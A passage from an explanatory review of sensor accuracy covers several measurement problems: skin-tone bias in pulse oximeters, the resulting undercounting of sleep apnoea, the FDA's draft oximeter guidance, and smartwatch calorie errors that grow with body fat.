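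*Improving heart rate monitoring in the obese with time-of-flight photoplethysmography (TOF-PPG)* (Badolato, Little and Le, 2024) proposes a more radical change for people with obesity. A time-of-flight sensor records how long light takes to return, so it can favour light that has travelled further through the tissue over light that has stayed near the surface. This targets signal loss that brighter light cannot fix, but the evidence comes from a simulation that depends on the same kind of assumptions about skin thickness and blood content as the other simulations.

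## Blood oxygen readings and skin tone

A blood oxygen reading depends on the size of the pulse in two colours of light, unlike a heart rate reading, which depends on the pulse's timing. Anything that changes the pulse size more in one colour than in the other will change the reading, so skin pigment can cause an error even when the signal is strong. In the two largest recent studies that measured skin tone, oximeters read about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This difference is smaller than the ordinary scatter in the readings, but it can greatly increase the share of low oxygen levels that a device misses.

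Nearly all of this evidence comes from finger sensors on hospital patients. Watches and rings use the same calculation, but their signal is weaker and they have been tested much less.

### From two colours to a percentage

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. A pulse oximeter estimates it with red light at 660 nm and infrared light at 940 nm. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. As oxygen falls, the pulse therefore grows in red light relative to infrared. The device expresses this as a ratio, R:

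R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

To turn R into a percentage, manufacturers need a calibration curve. Healthy volunteers breathe gas mixtures with progressively less oxygen, and at each level researchers record R and draw arterial blood. A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures the true saturation of the blood, and the manufacturer fits a curve through the pairs. Real curves are proprietary, but textbooks often use a straight line as an approximation:

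oxygen saturation (%) = 110 − 25R

If the pulse makes up 0.8% of the red light and 1.0% of the infrared, the ratio R is 0.8 and the device shows an oxygen saturation of 90%. If the pulse made up 0.7% of the red light instead, R would be 0.7 and the device would show 92.5%. A difference of 0.1% of the steady red light is enough to move the reading from a level that would worry most doctors to one that might not.

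### Why pigment does not cancel out

An oximeter divides the pulsing part of each light signal by the steady part, which is meant to remove the effect of skin tone. If melanin dims both parts by the same proportion, R, the ratio used to estimate blood oxygen, does not change, and the oximeter should work equally well on all skin tones.

However, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports that in experiments on live pigs, changes in oxygen had less effect on both red light absorption and the oximeter's output when the skin was pigmented. The table shows how this would affect a device calibrated on light skin if pigment reduced the rise in R by 10%, starting from R = 0.5. Both values are only illustrative.

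| True saturation | R in light skin | R in pigmented skin | Reading in pigmented skin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 97.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 90.75% | +0.75 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.13 | 81.75% | +1.75 |
| 70% | 1.60 | 1.49 | 72.75% | +2.75 |

The error is negligible in a healthy person and grows as blood oxygen falls. Laboratory studies in people have reported the same pattern. A test on healthy volunteers breathing ordinary air would therefore miss the error.

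### What hospital records showed

Concern about oximeters became widespread during the COVID-19 pandemic, after Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They searched hospital records for arterial blood samples taken within 10 minutes after an oximeter reading. Their main result, as reported in *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, was that when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, meaning low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses.

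The threefold difference is hard to dismiss, but it does not measure device error alone. Each percentage is the share of reassuring readings taken when oxygen was actually low, so it also depends on how common low oxygen was in that group. For example, an oximeter could be equally accurate for two groups, showing a reassuring 92% to 96% for 20% of the blood samples with low oxygen and 50% of the rest. If the first group has low oxygen in 50 of 1,000 samples, 10 of its 485 reassuring readings are wrong, or 2.1%. If the second group is sicker and has low oxygen in 150 of 1,000 samples, 30 of its 455 reassuring readings are wrong, or 6.6%, which is about three times the first group's rate even though the device is equally accurate for both.

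Timing is another weakness. A very ill patient's oxygen can drop within minutes, and staff may draw blood because the patient has just got worse, so the earlier reading may have been correct when the nurse recorded it. Such mismatches inflate the figures for everyone. They would create a gap between groups only if they were more common in one group, and the records cannot rule that out.

The records also contain race but not skin tone. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that hospitals do not routinely measure pigmentation, so researchers cannot add it to the records afterwards. The make of the oximeter also matters. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study, recommends that clinical researchers specify the manufacturer, model and sensor, take oximeter readings and blood samples at the same time, and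 account for abnormal forms of haemoglobin that distort the readings.

### Tests that measured skin tone

Two large studies have since taken simultaneous readings and measured skin with an instrument. The first, EquiOx, covered 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco, about 88 of whom (14%) had dark skin. *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) reports that the oximeters usually read too low, with a median error of −1.7 points. The adjusted errors were −1.6 points for dark skin, −1.8 for medium and −2.2 for light (Abella, *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, 2025).

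The oximeters' mean signed error was closest to zero on dark skin. But about 20% of readings were too high, and these were more common in patients with dark skin. Carolyn Hendrickson, who presented the study, called this "the worrisome direction" because a high reading can give false reassurance. Readings that were too high were also more common in patients with diabetes, hypertension, diseased limb arteries or a weak pulse signal.

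The adjusted gap between patients with dark and light skin was 0.5 points, but the gap between Black and White patients was 0.9 points. If pigment were the only cause, grouping patients by race should normally produce a smaller gap than grouping them by skin tone, because racial groups overlap in skin tone. Illnesses that are more common in one racial group could explain some of the difference between the two gaps. The difference could also be due to chance, since few patients had dark skin.

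The second study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), shows most clearly what these small errors mean for patients. It tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had lent to people with COVID-19 for use at home. The researchers recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units and deliberately included many with darker skin. Staff placed two of the oximeters on the same hand, noted the readings and immediately drew arterial blood, which produced 11,018 pairs of measurements. A spectrophotometer measured skin tone on the back of the hand.

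At the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on typical dark skin than on typical light skin, depending on the model. All five also tended to read too low when oxygen was high and too high when it was low. The upward shift on dark skin therefore made readings more accurate in well-oxygenated patients and less accurate in patients with low oxygen.

The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical advice if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues calculated how often a patient whose true saturation was 92% or less would get a reading above 94%, and so no warning. This ranged from 1.2% with the best device model to 26.9% with the worst for light skin, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Within any one model, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. The choice of model mattered just as much, since a light-skinned patient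 using the worst model was more likely to miss a warning than a dark-skinned patient using the best.

### How one or two points can hide low oxygen

A shift of 1.5 points can have this effect because many readings lie close to the threshold. For patients whose true saturation is 92%, an oximeter's readings might average 91.25% on light skin and 92.75% on dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. The display shows whole numbers, so a reading above 94% means a value of at least 94.5% before rounding. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 5% of those on light skin are that high, compared with 19% on dark skin.

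The standard measure of oximeter accuracy does not detect this difference at all. Regulators use the root mean square error, which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. In the example, the average error is −0.75 points on light skin and +0.75 on dark skin, so the result is the same for both:

√(2² + 0.75²) = 2.1 points

Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between skin tone and root mean square error, although oximeters missed low oxygen much more often for some skin tones than others. The measure mostly reflected random scatter, and it treats readings that are too high the same as readings that are too low.

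The same upward shift means fewer false alarms for people with dark skin. Raising the alert threshold would reduce missed cases for everyone but cause more false alarms. Another option is to use a different threshold for dark skin. But the models' overall ability to separate low from normal oxygen, which doesn't depend on the threshold chosen, also tended to be somewhat worse on darker skin. This suggests that part of the problem is lost information, which a new threshold cannot restore.

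The patients were much sicker than the people the NHS bought the devices for. Critically ill patients often have poor blood flow to the fingers, which can increase the effect of skin tone, so the gap may be smaller at home. Only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or less, and very few were below 88%, so the estimates for severely low oxygen are imprecise.

### Why other studies found no difference

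*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found that nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no effect of skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants, but only one of them had dark skin, so it could compare only light and medium tones. Another, with 295 emergency patients, found equal errors across skin tones but less stable signals in people with darker skin.

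Shryock (2025), in *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*, reports that a more recent trial, INSPIRE, found no occult hypoxaemia in 50 intensive care patients monitored with Masimo hospital oximeters. Masimo, the manufacturer, announced the findings. Hospital equipment may well be better than the cheap fingertip models, but finding no cases in 50 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the rate among dark-skinned patients could be higher still.

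Laboratory tests avoid the complications of illness and can test lower oxygen levels. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, 34 healthy volunteers wore popular models while researchers reduced their oxygen saturation in steps to 70%. Nine of the 11 models performed worse in the darkest skin group than in the lightest. Across all volunteers, five models had a root mean square error above 3 percentage points, the limit US regulators use.

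The null results are therefore not strong evidence that pigment has no effect. The evidence supports a small average shift in readings that varies by device and matters most when blood oxygen is low.

### The sleep apnoea undercount

When an oximeter is used overnight to help diagnose sleep apnoea, the size of a drop in oxygen matters more than the level, because the diagnosis depends partly on how far oxygen falls after a breathing disturbance. An oximeter that always read 1.5 points too high would still measure the drop correctly, since the error would cancel when the software subtracted one reading from another. But if pigment compresses the scale, as in the pig experiments, every drop looks smaller than it was. With the 10% compression in the table above, a true fall of 4.2 points would appear as 3.8.

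This matters because clinics score the severity of sleep apnoea with the apnoea-hypopnoea index, the number of breathing disturbances per hour of sleep. By the usual definitions, a score of 5 to 15 is mild, 15 to 30 is moderate and 30 or more is severe. Complete pauses in breathing normally count regardless of any drop in oxygen. Under a common rule, a partial reduction in airflow counts only if oxygen falls by at least 4 percentage points, so one with a drop measured as 3.8 points is not counted.

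In November 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, published evidence in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* that pulse oximetry may undercount breathing disturbances during sleep in Black patients. They used sleep recordings from two long-running US cohorts, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and the Sleep Heart Health Study. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that the share of airflow-defined breathing disturbances that met the criterion of a 4% drop in blood oxygen was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in MESA and 20% lower in the Sleep Heart Health Study.

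A reduction of that size can change a diagnosis. For example, someone might have 180 partial reductions in airflow and no complete pauses during seven hours of sleep. If 60% of these airflow reductions meet the oxygen criterion, 108 count and the score is 108 ÷ 7, or 15.4 per hour, which is moderate apnoea. If the share is 20% lower, at 48%, only 86 count and the score is 12.3, which is mild apnoea, although the person's breathing is the same. The effect would be smaller in someone whose disturbances were mostly complete pauses.

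The team also scored the disturbances by the heart's response, which can be measured without oxygen readings. This score showed no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, it was associated with later cardiovascular events or death in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores were not. Both findings make it less likely that Black participants simply had milder disturbances.

These findings do not prove that the oximeter was at fault. The study compared people by race and, as is normal in sleep research, had no arterial blood samples to show how far oxygen actually fell. Oxygen can drop less after a breathing disturbance for physiological reasons, such as a shorter disturbance or a larger oxygen reserve.

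An earlier analysis by the same team covered 1,955 MESA participants. MD Newsline reports that Black and White participants had similar apnoea scores, at 19.4 and 18.7 per hour, but that measured oxygen fell less in Black participants for a given loss of breathing. The similar scores could still hide an undercount in Black participants, who may have had more breathing disturbances to begin with because they had a higher average BMI, a risk factor for apnoea. They were also about twice as likely to smoke, and smoking puts carbon monoxide in the blood, which can make an oximeter read too high. A study that measured skin tone would help to separate these explanations.

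Ali Azarbarzin, the first author, argues for making the measurement accurate for everyone instead of setting separate diagnostic thresholds for each race. Skin tone varies widely within any racial group, so a race-based threshold would overcorrect for some people and undercorrect for others.

### Watches and rings

A fingertip clip usually shines light through the finger to a detector on the other side, whereas a watch measures the light that scatters back. Both calculate R the same way, but the pulse signal is much smaller at the wrist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a pulse of 0.3% of the steady light as an example of a weak signal for testing medical oximeters, and pulses that small are common at the wrist.

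A weak pulse makes R very sensitive to noise. On a finger where the pulse is 1% of the infrared light, an error of 0.1% of the steady red light moves the reading by 2.5 points. On a wrist where the pulse is 0.3%, an error of 0.03% has the same effect. Movement can cause larger errors. If it changes both colours by the same proportion, and by much more than the pulse does, R approaches 1 and the textbook formula gives 85%, whatever the wearer's true saturation. This is why many watches take oxygen readings only when the wearer is still or asleep.

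Anything else that reduces the pulse at the wrist, such as thicker skin or cold hands, should therefore affect oxygen readings more than heart rate. Pigment could both add noise and cause the compression of R seen in the pigs. The size of these effects in popular watches and rings is uncertain, because the large hospital studies used finger sensors, and results from one fingertip model don't apply even to another.

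Engineers at Tufts University developed ChromaSense, an experimental wrist oximeter that measures skin colour and adjusts its light accordingly. HospiMedica's *Adaptive Pulse Oximeter Improves Oxygen Measurement Across Skin Tones* describes two tests. In the first, readings from 50 people at normal saturation were within 1.4% of those from a standard oximeter. This is weak evidence about accuracy across skin tones, because the comparison would not reveal any error that both oximeters share, and the error should be smallest at normal saturation anyway.

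The second test is more persuasive. Healthy volunteers at the University of California, San Francisco, lowered their blood oxygen saturation to levels between 70% and 100%. The device's error against arterial blood was 2.87%, only just inside the 3% limit, with no observable bias by skin tone. The result needs repeating in enough dark-skinned people to rule out a gap of about one percentage point, because a gap that size was clinically important in the English study.

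### Calibration that takes account of skin tone

Brighter light makes the pulse easier to detect, but it does not change R and so cannot correct a distortion in it. To remove the kind of error shown in the table, the device needs a different calibration curve for pigmented skin. In that example, the right curve would be approximately

oxygen saturation (%) = 111.4 − 27.8R

With the corrected curve, an R of 1.13 gives the true value of 80%, instead of the original curve's 81.75%. A device could measure skin tone with an extra colour sensor and choose the curve to match, or a model could take the skin measurement as an input alongside R. However, the corrected curve is steeper, so any noise in R causes about 11% more error in the reading than it did with the original.

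Some researchers have trained models on hospital records to predict true saturation from the oximeter reading and the patient's race. The training data can make such a model look better than it is. In the English study, half of all blood samples had a saturation between 94% and 97%. A model that pulled every reading towards 96% would have a low average error on data like these, but it would miss patients with low oxygen. A fair test of any correction would use people who were not in the training data and report how many cases of low saturation the correction missed for each skin tone.

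Measured skin tone would be a better input than race. The device should measure it at the sensor's location, because pigmentation varies over the body. For example, the fingertip is usually paler than the back of the hand.

### What the FDA has proposed

The 2017 international standard, which most manufacturers followed until recently, required data from only 10 people and had no requirement about skin tone. Martin and colleagues point out that it also relied on root mean square error alone to measure accuracy. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025), proposes much more demanding tests. It recommends a laboratory study of at least 150 healthy people in which researchers lower participants' oxygen saturation in steps to 70% and collect at least 3,000 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood sample.

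Researchers would grade each participant's forehead on the ten-shade Monk scale, and at least a quarter of participants would have to fall in each of three bands (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). They would also calculate the individual typology angle from instrument measurements of the forehead and the skin where the sensor sits. At least half of the people in the darkest band would need an angle of −50° or lower, which prevents a manufacturer from filling the band with people who barely qualify.

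The device would have to meet three criteria:

- The root mean square error across all participants is below 3 points.
- The average error differs between any two Monk bands by less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is 70% to 85%.
- The average error differs by less than the same amounts across a 100-degree change in typology angle at the sensor.

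Martin and colleagues consider a 1.5-point limit too lenient, because differences of up to that size were associated with large differences in missed low oxygen in their study. However, the rule is somewhat stricter than it looks, because a manufacturer must show with statistical confidence that the gap is below the limit. If the study can estimate the gap only to within 0.6 points either way, the measured gap has to be under 0.9. Even so, the rule directly limits only average error. Adding a limit on the share of low saturations that the device reads as normal, by skin tone, would address missed cases more directly.

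The draft handles missing data well. It recommends that manufacturers keep every participant in the analysis, including those with invalid or missing readings, and report how many readings were incomplete. This would prevent a device from appearing accurate on dark skin because its failed readings were left out. Testing only healthy volunteers is a larger limitation. The root mean square error in EquiOx was 3.9 points, above the proposed limit, which suggests that laboratory tests can underestimate the error in very ill patients.

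These tests would not apply to most watches and rings. The draft guidance excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA does not review before sale. The boundary is less clear when a wellness sensor supplies data to a medical function, such as software that warns of sleep apnoea. The FDA says only that the guidance may be informative for those products. Wearers are unlikely to know which category a reading falls into.

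### Where regulation stood in late 2026

The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising it was one of the FDA's second-tier priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, which means the agency intends to publish it as resources permit. The final version will still only recommend methods, and manufacturers may use others to satisfy the law.

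RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the trade associations AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association objected that the draft departed from the international standard. AdvaMed also argued that the FDA had not sufficiently justified the extra clinical testing. That concern is reasonable for small firms, but a study of 10 people cannot reliably detect a gap of 1 or 2 points between skin tones. A new edition of the standard appeared in 2026, and Medtronic, a large device manufacturer, links it to growing expectations that companies test defined skin-tone groups.

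Several manufacturers won FDA clearance for new hospital oximeters in 2026 without waiting for the final guidance. Medtronic announced in June that the agency had cleared its Nellcor system with a new signal processor, which the company had tested on people across the full range of skin tones. Philips followed in July with a reusable finger clip, for which Pennic (2026) reports a root mean square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. In October, Masimo (2026) announced the clearance of a system called smartSET.

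These devices may be real improvements, but the announcements are weak evidence of equal accuracy. Medtronic and Philips used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and clearance does not yet require meeting the draft's skin-tone criteria. An overall error of 1.6 points is low, but readings could still average 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 too high on dark skin, a gap of 1.5. The FDA plans to publish a list of oximeters whose labels state that they perform comparably across skin tones. Buyers need that list, or the error for each group, to tell whether a new oximeter has closed the gap, because clearance alone does not show this.

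## Smartwatch calorie estimates and body fat

A watch can measure heart rate to within a few beats per minute and still get calories badly wrong, because people use different amounts of energy per heartbeat. In a 2026 test of four popular watches, the average error for a short cycling session ranged from 32% to 78%, and errors were larger in people with more body fat. The most likely cause is the formula that converts heart rate into calories, but this is hard to prove because manufacturers keep their formulas secret.

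### How a watch estimates calories

The body uses oxygen to release energy from food. Researchers therefore measure energy use by having a person breathe through a mask while an analyser records the oxygen they consume and the carbon dioxide they produce. This is called indirect calorimetry. The Weir equation converts the two gases, in litres per minute, into energy:

kilocalories per minute = 3.941 × oxygen + 1.106 × carbon dioxide

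Someone who consumes 2 litres of oxygen and produces 1.8 litres of carbon dioxide per minute is using 9.9 kilocalories per minute, or about 5 for each litre of oxygen. (A "calorie" on a watch or a food label is a kilocalorie.)

A watch can't analyse breath, so it relies on signals that tend to rise with oxygen use. Apple (2024) lists heart rate, acceleration, rotation, elevation and location, and says that its software prioritises different signals in different types of workout. The watch also uses information that the wearer supplies. Apple's user guide lists height, weight, gender, age and wheelchair status, but not body fat.

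A well-known public formula shows how this kind of estimate works. Keytel and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction of energy expenditure from heart rate monitoring during submaximal exercise*, measured 115 people aged 18 to 45 who exercised regularly, at three intensities on a treadmill or bicycle. They then fitted equations to the results. The version for people whose fitness is unknown gives energy in kilojoules per minute, and dividing by 4.184 converts it to kilocalories:

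men: −55.10 + 0.631 × heart rate + 0.199 × weight + 0.202 × age

women: −20.40 + 0.447 × heart rate − 0.126 × weight + 0.074 × age

For a 30-year-old man with a heart rate of 130, the formula gives 11.7 kilocalories per minute if he weighs 80 kg and 13.1 if he weighs 110 kg. For a woman of the same age and heart rate, the same increase in weight lowers the estimate from 7.1 to 6.2. Weight has opposite effects because the formula reflects how weight happened to relate to calories burned at a given heart rate among those 115 people. Perhaps the heavier men tended to have more muscle, while the heavier women tended to be less fit and reached a given heart rate with less work. Either pattern might not hold in people who don't exercise regularly.

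### Why body fat and fitness matter

A fit person's heart pumps more blood, and so delivers more oxygen, with each beat. In tests by Keytel and colleagues, people working at 77% of their maximum heart rate used about 62% of their maximum oxygen uptake. Suppose two 30-year-old men, both weighing 80 kg, are cycling at 144 beats per minute, about 77% of the usual maximum for their age. One can take up at most 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute, and the other only 30.

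fit man: 0.62 × 50 × 80 = 2,480 ml of oxygen, or about 12 kilocalories per minute

unfit man: 0.62 × 30 × 80 = 1,488 ml of oxygen, or about 7 kilocalories per minute

The formula gives both men 13.8. That is slightly high for the fit man and nearly double the true figure for the unfit one.

Body fat can cause the same kind of error. Fat adds to a person's weight but uses little oxygen during exercise, so someone with a lot of it usually has a lower oxygen capacity per kilogram. A muscular man and a man with obesity can have the same age, height and weight, and a watch with no other data about them can't distinguish between them.

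The people who supply the data for these formulas are often lean. In another heart rate study, *Use of heart rate to predict energy expenditure*, the 89 participants had an average BMI of 24.5 for men and 23.3 for women. Hogue, Khoury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 studies in *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* and listed people with higher BMI among the groups that researchers have neglected. They also found that calorie estimates had improved less than any other measurement. Calorie estimates from recent devices were still off by 10% to 40%, while step counts during steady walking were commonly off by less than 5%.

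Estimates based on motion have a different weakness, because a sensor can count extra movement as extra work. People with obesity often walk less efficiently, moving their bodies more to cover the same distance. A device on the hip may also tilt or sit further from the body's centre of mass. *Validity of Accelerometers for the Evaluation of Energy Expenditure* (Pisanu, Deledda and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 17 studies of people with overweight or obesity and found most of the estimates inaccurate, with a general tendency to read too high during exercise. Some devices correlated well with the reference measurement but agreed with it poorly. A device that always read 40% too high, for example, would still have a perfect correlation.

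### Four watches on a bicycle

Kostrna and colleagues tested calorie estimates with the same cycling protocol as in their heart rate study, apparently in the same group of 58 Hispanic adults, whose average age was 23. Each person sat still for 5 minutes, cycled for 10 while alternating between moderate and vigorous effort, and rested for 5. A portable analyser measured their breath throughout. The researchers entered the same age, sex, height and weight into every watch and measured body fat with a handheld device that passes a weak current through the body.

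| Watch | People analysed | Mean signed error (kcal) | Mean absolute error (kcal) | Mean absolute error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 52 | +21.6 | 33.6 | 35.7 |
| Fitbit Sense 2 | 44 | +3.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 | 50 | +56.8 | 58.3 | 66.5 |
| Garmin Forerunner 955 | 51 | +68.6 | 71.5 | 77.6 |

Dividing the errors in kilocalories by the percentage errors suggests that the session used only 90 to 100 kilocalories, so an average overestimate of 69 kilocalories is very large. The signed and absolute errors are nearly equal for the Garmin and the Samsung, so almost all their errors were overestimates. The Apple Watch and the Fitbit made both overestimates and underestimates.

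Error in the calorie estimates rose with body fat on all four watches, both in kilocalories and as a percentage, and the increase differed significantly between brands. Error in kilocalories rose more steeply for the Garmin and Samsung than for the Apple Watch, as did percentage error for the Garmin and Fitbit. The signed error also rose, so the watches became more likely to overestimate as body fat increased.

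The Fitbit's small average error depends on which readings the researchers kept. They discarded any estimate that was 1 kilocalorie or less, or more than 4.5 times the reference value. Seven Fitbit readings, about 13% of its total, were above the upper limit. With the outliers included, its mean signed error rises from 3.1 to 128.6 kilocalories, the worst of the four devices. If those seven readings account for the whole change, they were too high by about 900 kilocalories on average.

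Kostrna and colleagues had planned to exclude outliers but chose the limits only after looking at the data. They applied the same limits to every watch and reported the results both ways, which is reasonable. Still, someone exercising at home has no gas analyser to identify absurd readings. If the seven excluded people had more body fat than average, removing them would also make the Fitbit's accuracy gap by body fat look smaller than it is.

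The study found no effect of skin tone, but this is weak evidence. As in the heart rate study, only four people had type V skin, and nobody had type I, II or VI. The Apple Watch's absolute error varied between people with a standard deviation of 26 kilocalories, so an average from four people is uncertain by about 25 kilocalories either way, which is three-quarters of the watch's average error. The study could therefore easily have missed a substantial difference for type V.

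The protocol may have exaggerated the errors. The watches were in indoor cycling mode for all 20 minutes, but the participants cycled for only half that time. A cycling formula may overestimate calories during recovery, because the heart rate is still high. Each person also completed only one session. Apple says its watch estimates calories more accurately once it has gauged the wearer's fitness from recorded runs, so the estimates might improve after weeks of use.

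### Is the sensor or the formula to blame?

Heart rate errors are unlikely to be the main reason calorie errors are larger in people with more body fat. Simulations do suggest that obesity weakens the optical pulse signal, which could lead to wrong heart rates and therefore wrong calorie counts. But in the cycling protocol, Kostrna and colleagues found average heart rate errors of only 2.5 to 3.9 beats per minute, and these did not grow detectably with body fat, while absolute calorie errors did.

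The public formula gives a rough idea of how much a heart rate error matters. The Garmin's average heart rate error was 2.9 beats per minute. Even if every error were in the same direction, for a man this would add

2.9 × 0.631 × 20 minutes ÷ 4.184 = 9 kilocalories

The Garmin's average calorie error was 71 kilocalories. For the Fitbit, the same calculation gives 12 kilocalories out of an average error of 31, so the sensor could matter more for the Fitbit. These figures are only a guide because the watches use their own formulas.

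Lertyongphati, Udomkhwamsuk and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of central adiposity on the heart rate and calorie estimation accuracy*, tested the sensors during running as well as cycling. Forty Thai adults wore four watches for 45 minutes. The heart rate error was no larger in the 22 people whose waist measured more than half their height. The Apple Watch's error was 1.4 beats per minute in this group and 1.7 in the others. But the group's average BMI was 29, so the result may not apply to severe obesity.

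The same study reported that calorie estimates were consistent across all four watches, including two cheap ones with average heart rate errors of 7 to 9 beats per minute. Lertyongphati and colleagues calculated these estimates by putting each watch's heart rate into the formula by Keytel and colleagues. They treated the formula's result for heart rate from a chest strap as the true value. The comparison shows that moderate heart rate errors have little effect on the total, but it can't detect an error in the formula. If the formula gives 300 kilocalories for someone who used 200, the watch and the strap both give about 300 and appear accurate. Lertyongphati and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not describe the calorie counts that the watches display.

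This evidence suggests that the formula is a larger problem than the sensor. If so, a brighter light or a better detector would do little to improve calorie estimates, because the formula lacks information it needs about the wearer's body.

### What a wrong count does to someone managing their weight

Many people use calorie counts to decide how much they can eat. If a watch overestimated each bike ride by 69 kilocalories, someone who rode five times a week and ate back all the calories it recorded would eat about 345 extra kilocalories a week. That is roughly a small meal, which would slow weight loss a little but is unlikely to cause much weight gain by itself. Eating to match one of the Fitbit's outliers, an overestimate of about 900 kilocalories, would add more in one day than those five rides combined.

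Whether people eat more to replace the calories their watch shows as burned is uncertain. The scoping review *Investigating the psychology of eating after exercise* reports that a single bout of exercise does not generally make people eat more to compensate. It also notes that exercise programmes often produce less weight loss than their planned energy use would predict. Settling the question would require an experiment that gave people accurate or inflated calorie counts and then tracked their weight, and neither finding comes from such an experiment.

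Errors in recording food are probably a bigger problem. *Reducing bias and enhancing equity in AI-enabled precision nutrition* (Mai, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with high BMI or little education understate their energy intake by 20% to 30%. Suppose someone eats and burns 2,400 kilocalories a day, so their weight is stable, but they record eating only 1,800 and their watch overestimates what they burn by 70. Their app shows a daily deficit of 670 kilocalories when the real deficit is zero. The food diary accounts for 600 of that, and both errors make the diet look more successful than it is.

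Kostrna and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate watch might still be useful for tracking changes in one person over time. This works if the error stays the same. But if the error depends on body fat, it may shrink as the person loses weight. The watch would then show fewer calories for the same ride partly because it had become more accurate, and the wearer could easily think they were working less hard.

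### An algorithm for people with obesity

One possible remedy is to build a model specifically for people with obesity. *Developing and comparing a new BMI inclusive energy expenditure algorithm* (Wei, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses only a smartwatch's accelerometer and gyroscope and the wearer's personal details. The model avoids the problem of interpreting heart rate because it doesn't use it, but its only measure of activity is wrist movement.

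Twenty-seven people with a BMI of at least 30 took part in the laboratory study, but one was excluded from the analysis because of an equipment failure. Participants did 12 activities for up to five minutes each, from lying down and typing to squats, fast walking and a step test, while a gas analyser measured their energy use. The model estimates energy use in metabolic equivalents (METs). One MET is roughly the energy a person uses sitting quietly, or about 1 kilocalorie per kilogram of body weight per hour.

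The model works in two stages. A classifier first labels each stretch of data as sedentary or not. The model assigns 1 MET to stretches labelled sedentary. For the others, a second model estimates the METs from the strength and rhythm of the movement, together with age, sex, weight, height and BMI. With 60-second stretches, 95% of those labelled sedentary were sedentary, but the classifier recognised only 63% of all sedentary stretches. It misclassified the rest as activity, often because people were moving their hands while sitting. The second stage limits the resulting error, since it can still give these stretches a low MET value.

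Wei and colleagues tested the model on each participant after training it on all the others. At 60 seconds, its root mean square error was 0.281 METs. The next best method, which uses a sensor on the hip, had an error of 0.317 METs. For someone who weighs 100 kg, the difference is about 4 kilocalories an hour. Two other wrist methods had larger errors of 0.384 and 0.395 METs.

Over 12.8-second stretches, a hip method had a lower error than the new model (0.301 against 0.333). Over 30-second stretches, the new model was slightly ahead of the best hip method, but the difference was not statistically significant. A watch that comes close to a hip sensor's accuracy is still useful, because people are more willing to keep wearing a watch.

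A separate group of 25 people wore the watch, a hip sensor and a chest camera for two days of ordinary life, and 19 of them provided enough data to analyse. The main result was that 95.03% of the watch's minute-by-minute estimates fell within an acceptable range of those from the best hip method. This is almost no evidence of accuracy, because the range was the limits of agreement between the two methods, which normally contain about 95% of the differences by design. If the methods had disagreed twice as much, the range would have been twice as wide and still contained about 95%.

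Wei and colleagues also used the camera footage to identify what people were doing in the minutes when the two methods disagreed most. They compared both estimates with standard MET values for those activities, and the new model was slightly more accurate (an error of 0.294 against 0.309). However, they did not measure breath outside the laboratory, and they had warned that standard values may not reflect individual differences among people with obesity.

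The footage was more useful for showing why a wrist sensor fails. The model underestimated energy use when people walked with a phone to their ear or pushed a shopping trolley, and overestimated it when they sat scrolling on a phone. People of any weight would probably get these errors.

### Would separate models help?

The study by Wei and colleagues included only people with obesity, so it cannot show whether the model's error of 0.281 METs is larger than, smaller than or the same as its error in lean people.

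The study also can't show that training on people with obesity made the difference. Wei and colleagues retrained the rival methods on the same participants, which made the comparison fairer but meant that every method had learned from people with obesity. The new method therefore performed better because of its design. To test whether a separate model for people with obesity helps, researchers would need to train the same design on lean people, on people with obesity and on a mixture, using equal numbers each time, and then test every version on new people from both groups.

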